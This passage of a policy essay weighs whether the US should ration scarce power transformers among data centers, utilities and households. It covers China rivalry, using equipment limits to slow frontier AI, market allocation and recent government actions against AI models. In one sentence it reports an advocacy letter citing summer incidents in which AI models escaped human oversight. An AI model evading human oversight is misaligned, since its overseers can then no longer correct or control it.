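Rivalry with China is the main reason to consider this policy, but it is also a reason to doubt that transformers are the right target. China can make its own transformers and build power plants quickly, while American export controls limit its access to the best chips. The United States has the chips but struggles to power them. Faster delivery of transformers would therefore address an American weakness, though keeping advanced chips out of China probably does more to preserve the American lead.

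### Putting the grid and households first

A data center builder can outbid a utility because it loses more money when its assets sit idle, even if the utility's customers would suffer more from a delay. Data center builders also have more alternatives. A company can buy fuel cells, train its model in another state or rent someone else's chips, but a town depends on its local substation. Households also help pay for the grid whose capacity data centers are using up.

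The organizations closest to this position usually want to limit grid connections or increase equipment supply rather than take production slots from data centers. In November 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for the PJM electricity market, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked federal regulators to stop PJM from connecting data centers it couldn't serve reliably. The Center for American Progress wants more grid equipment made in the United States. Utility associations asked Congress in 2022 for Defense Production Act money to raise transformer output.

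A late transformer can reduce a neighborhood's backup capacity or delay power to a new housing development, but it rarely leaves homes dark. So the strongest version of this policy would rate only orders for transformers that replace failed ones. At the plant in the example, five such orders a year would lengthen everyone else's wait by about seven weeks. Reserving 60 slots for utilities would protect much more growth, but it would also help utilities that are buying transformers mainly to supply data centers.

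Competition with China strengthens the case for keeping spare transformers. A Chinese attack on the grid during a war could destroy transformers that take years to replace, and the shortage would affect shipyards and weapons plants as well as homes. Competition is also a reason not to give utilities broad priority, because that would delay American AI developers but not Chinese ones.

The August order on foreign equipment could remove Chinese suppliers and make spares harder to get. Manufacturers want clearer rules for software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*).

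### Limiting equipment to slow frontier AI

Many people who want slower AI think that companies are building dangerous systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents over the summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. If they are right, a year's delay could give researchers and lawmakers valuable time.

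Limiting power equipment has some advantages as a way to enforce a delay. Large power transformers are few, heavy and visible, and inspectors don't have to understand an AI model or trust a company's account of it. After two years, a strict limit would have set a leading developer back by about a year, or less if it took over other companies' capacity.

The limit would also slow hospitals' and retailers' computing along with frontier training, and hurt midsize AI developers more than the leaders. Its effect could fade quickly once officials lifted it. The leading developers would have money, better chips and better training methods ready for the new sites, so they would make up some of the lost time. A limit on chips would be more precise, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and chips determine computing capacity more directly than transformers do.

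The ARI letter, whose signers include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, asks for binding safety standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws, but doesn't mention power equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed limits on chips and training. Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to proposing equipment rationing in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to slow AI down. A moratorium would stop new sites from using transformers, but it would do so by limiting construction, and factories could still sell transformers to other buyers.

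China is the biggest difficulty for this position. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, an American limit lasting two years could let them catch up, and Washington couldn't impose the same limit on them because China makes its own transformers. A treaty could apply the limit to both countries. Each side could check compliance by counting the other's large substations by satellite and comparing them with declared data centers, although small or underground sites would be harder to find.

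### Leaving it to buyers and sellers

Grabow, of the Cato Institute, criticizes the Defense Production Act mainly for its subsidies, but his argument also applies to rationing. High prices have already led manufacturers to expand in Alabama, Mississippi and Virginia. If officials guaranteed transformers to favored buyers, those buyers would have less reason to standardize designs, share spares or repair old units. Manufacturers might also hesitate to add capacity if the government could later redirect it to other buyers.

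Opponents of rationing can also point to the October 2026 energy awards in places with close congressional races. A power to decide which companies get transformers would attract even more lobbying than a $1 billion fund. It would also pass to the next president, and Farber jokingly suggests that a truly socialist president could find the act useful.

This position is weak because prices reflect what buyers can pay, and a utility's customers can't easily bid for a more reliable grid. The government also already influences the market. The Navy has ratings, federal money supports selected power projects, and the August order may exclude some foreign suppliers. Someone who wanted to leave the queue to buyers and sellers would have to object to some of these policies too.

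Supporters of this view disagree about whether to limit Chinese equipment. Some would welcome Chinese transformers that arrive in a year, because they shorten the queue for everyone. Others accept limits on equipment that a foreign government might control, but want open competition among the remaining suppliers. Their security argument is strongest for inverters.

### What officials have done so far

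The administration has mostly tried to build AI infrastructure faster. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the transformers and switchgear they depend on. That October the Energy Secretary asked federal regulators to speed up connecting large customers to the transmission system. Since then Trump has spread the energy powers in the Defense Production Act among three departments. These steps would make little sense if officials wanted to limit data centers.

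They have been much more willing to restrict particular AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

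These actions make governments less likely to ration equipment as a way to control AI. A government worried about one model could withdraw it within days and restore it once the problem was fixed. Withholding transformers today would affect models that companies haven't designed yet, and would harm developers that had done nothing wrong. But the June episode shows that officials will use a law written for another purpose when they think a model is dangerous, so the lack of a law written for controlling AI wouldn't necessarily stop them by itself from rationing transformers.

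Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for AI was narrower. His October 2023 executive order used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report large training runs, safety test results and very large computing clusters. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips by a common measure and would draw roughly 110 megawatts. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a court had ruled on this use of the act. The order is a precedent for collecting the information rationing would need, but Biden did not use the act to control who received chips or power.

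Congress has moved closer to limiting AI directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and his co-writers count it among three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If Congress passed any of these bills, officials who wanted to slow AI would have a much clearer legal basis than section 101(b).

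Over the next two years, ratings for power plants and utility substations that serve data centers seem fairly likely, because they fit both the administration's goals and the energy provisions of the law. Ratings for hyperscalers' own equipment are possible but less likely. Formal rationing in favor of households would probably require a disaster, such as an attack or storm that destroyed dozens of large transformers at once. The shortage would then be obvious, and the public would probably accept that hospitals and homes came before new data centers.

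A serious AI accident would be less likely to lead to transformer rationing. Officials would first act against the model, the company and perhaps the chips. They might turn off a data center's power in an emergency, but they could do that at the substation without knowing who was next in line for a transformer.
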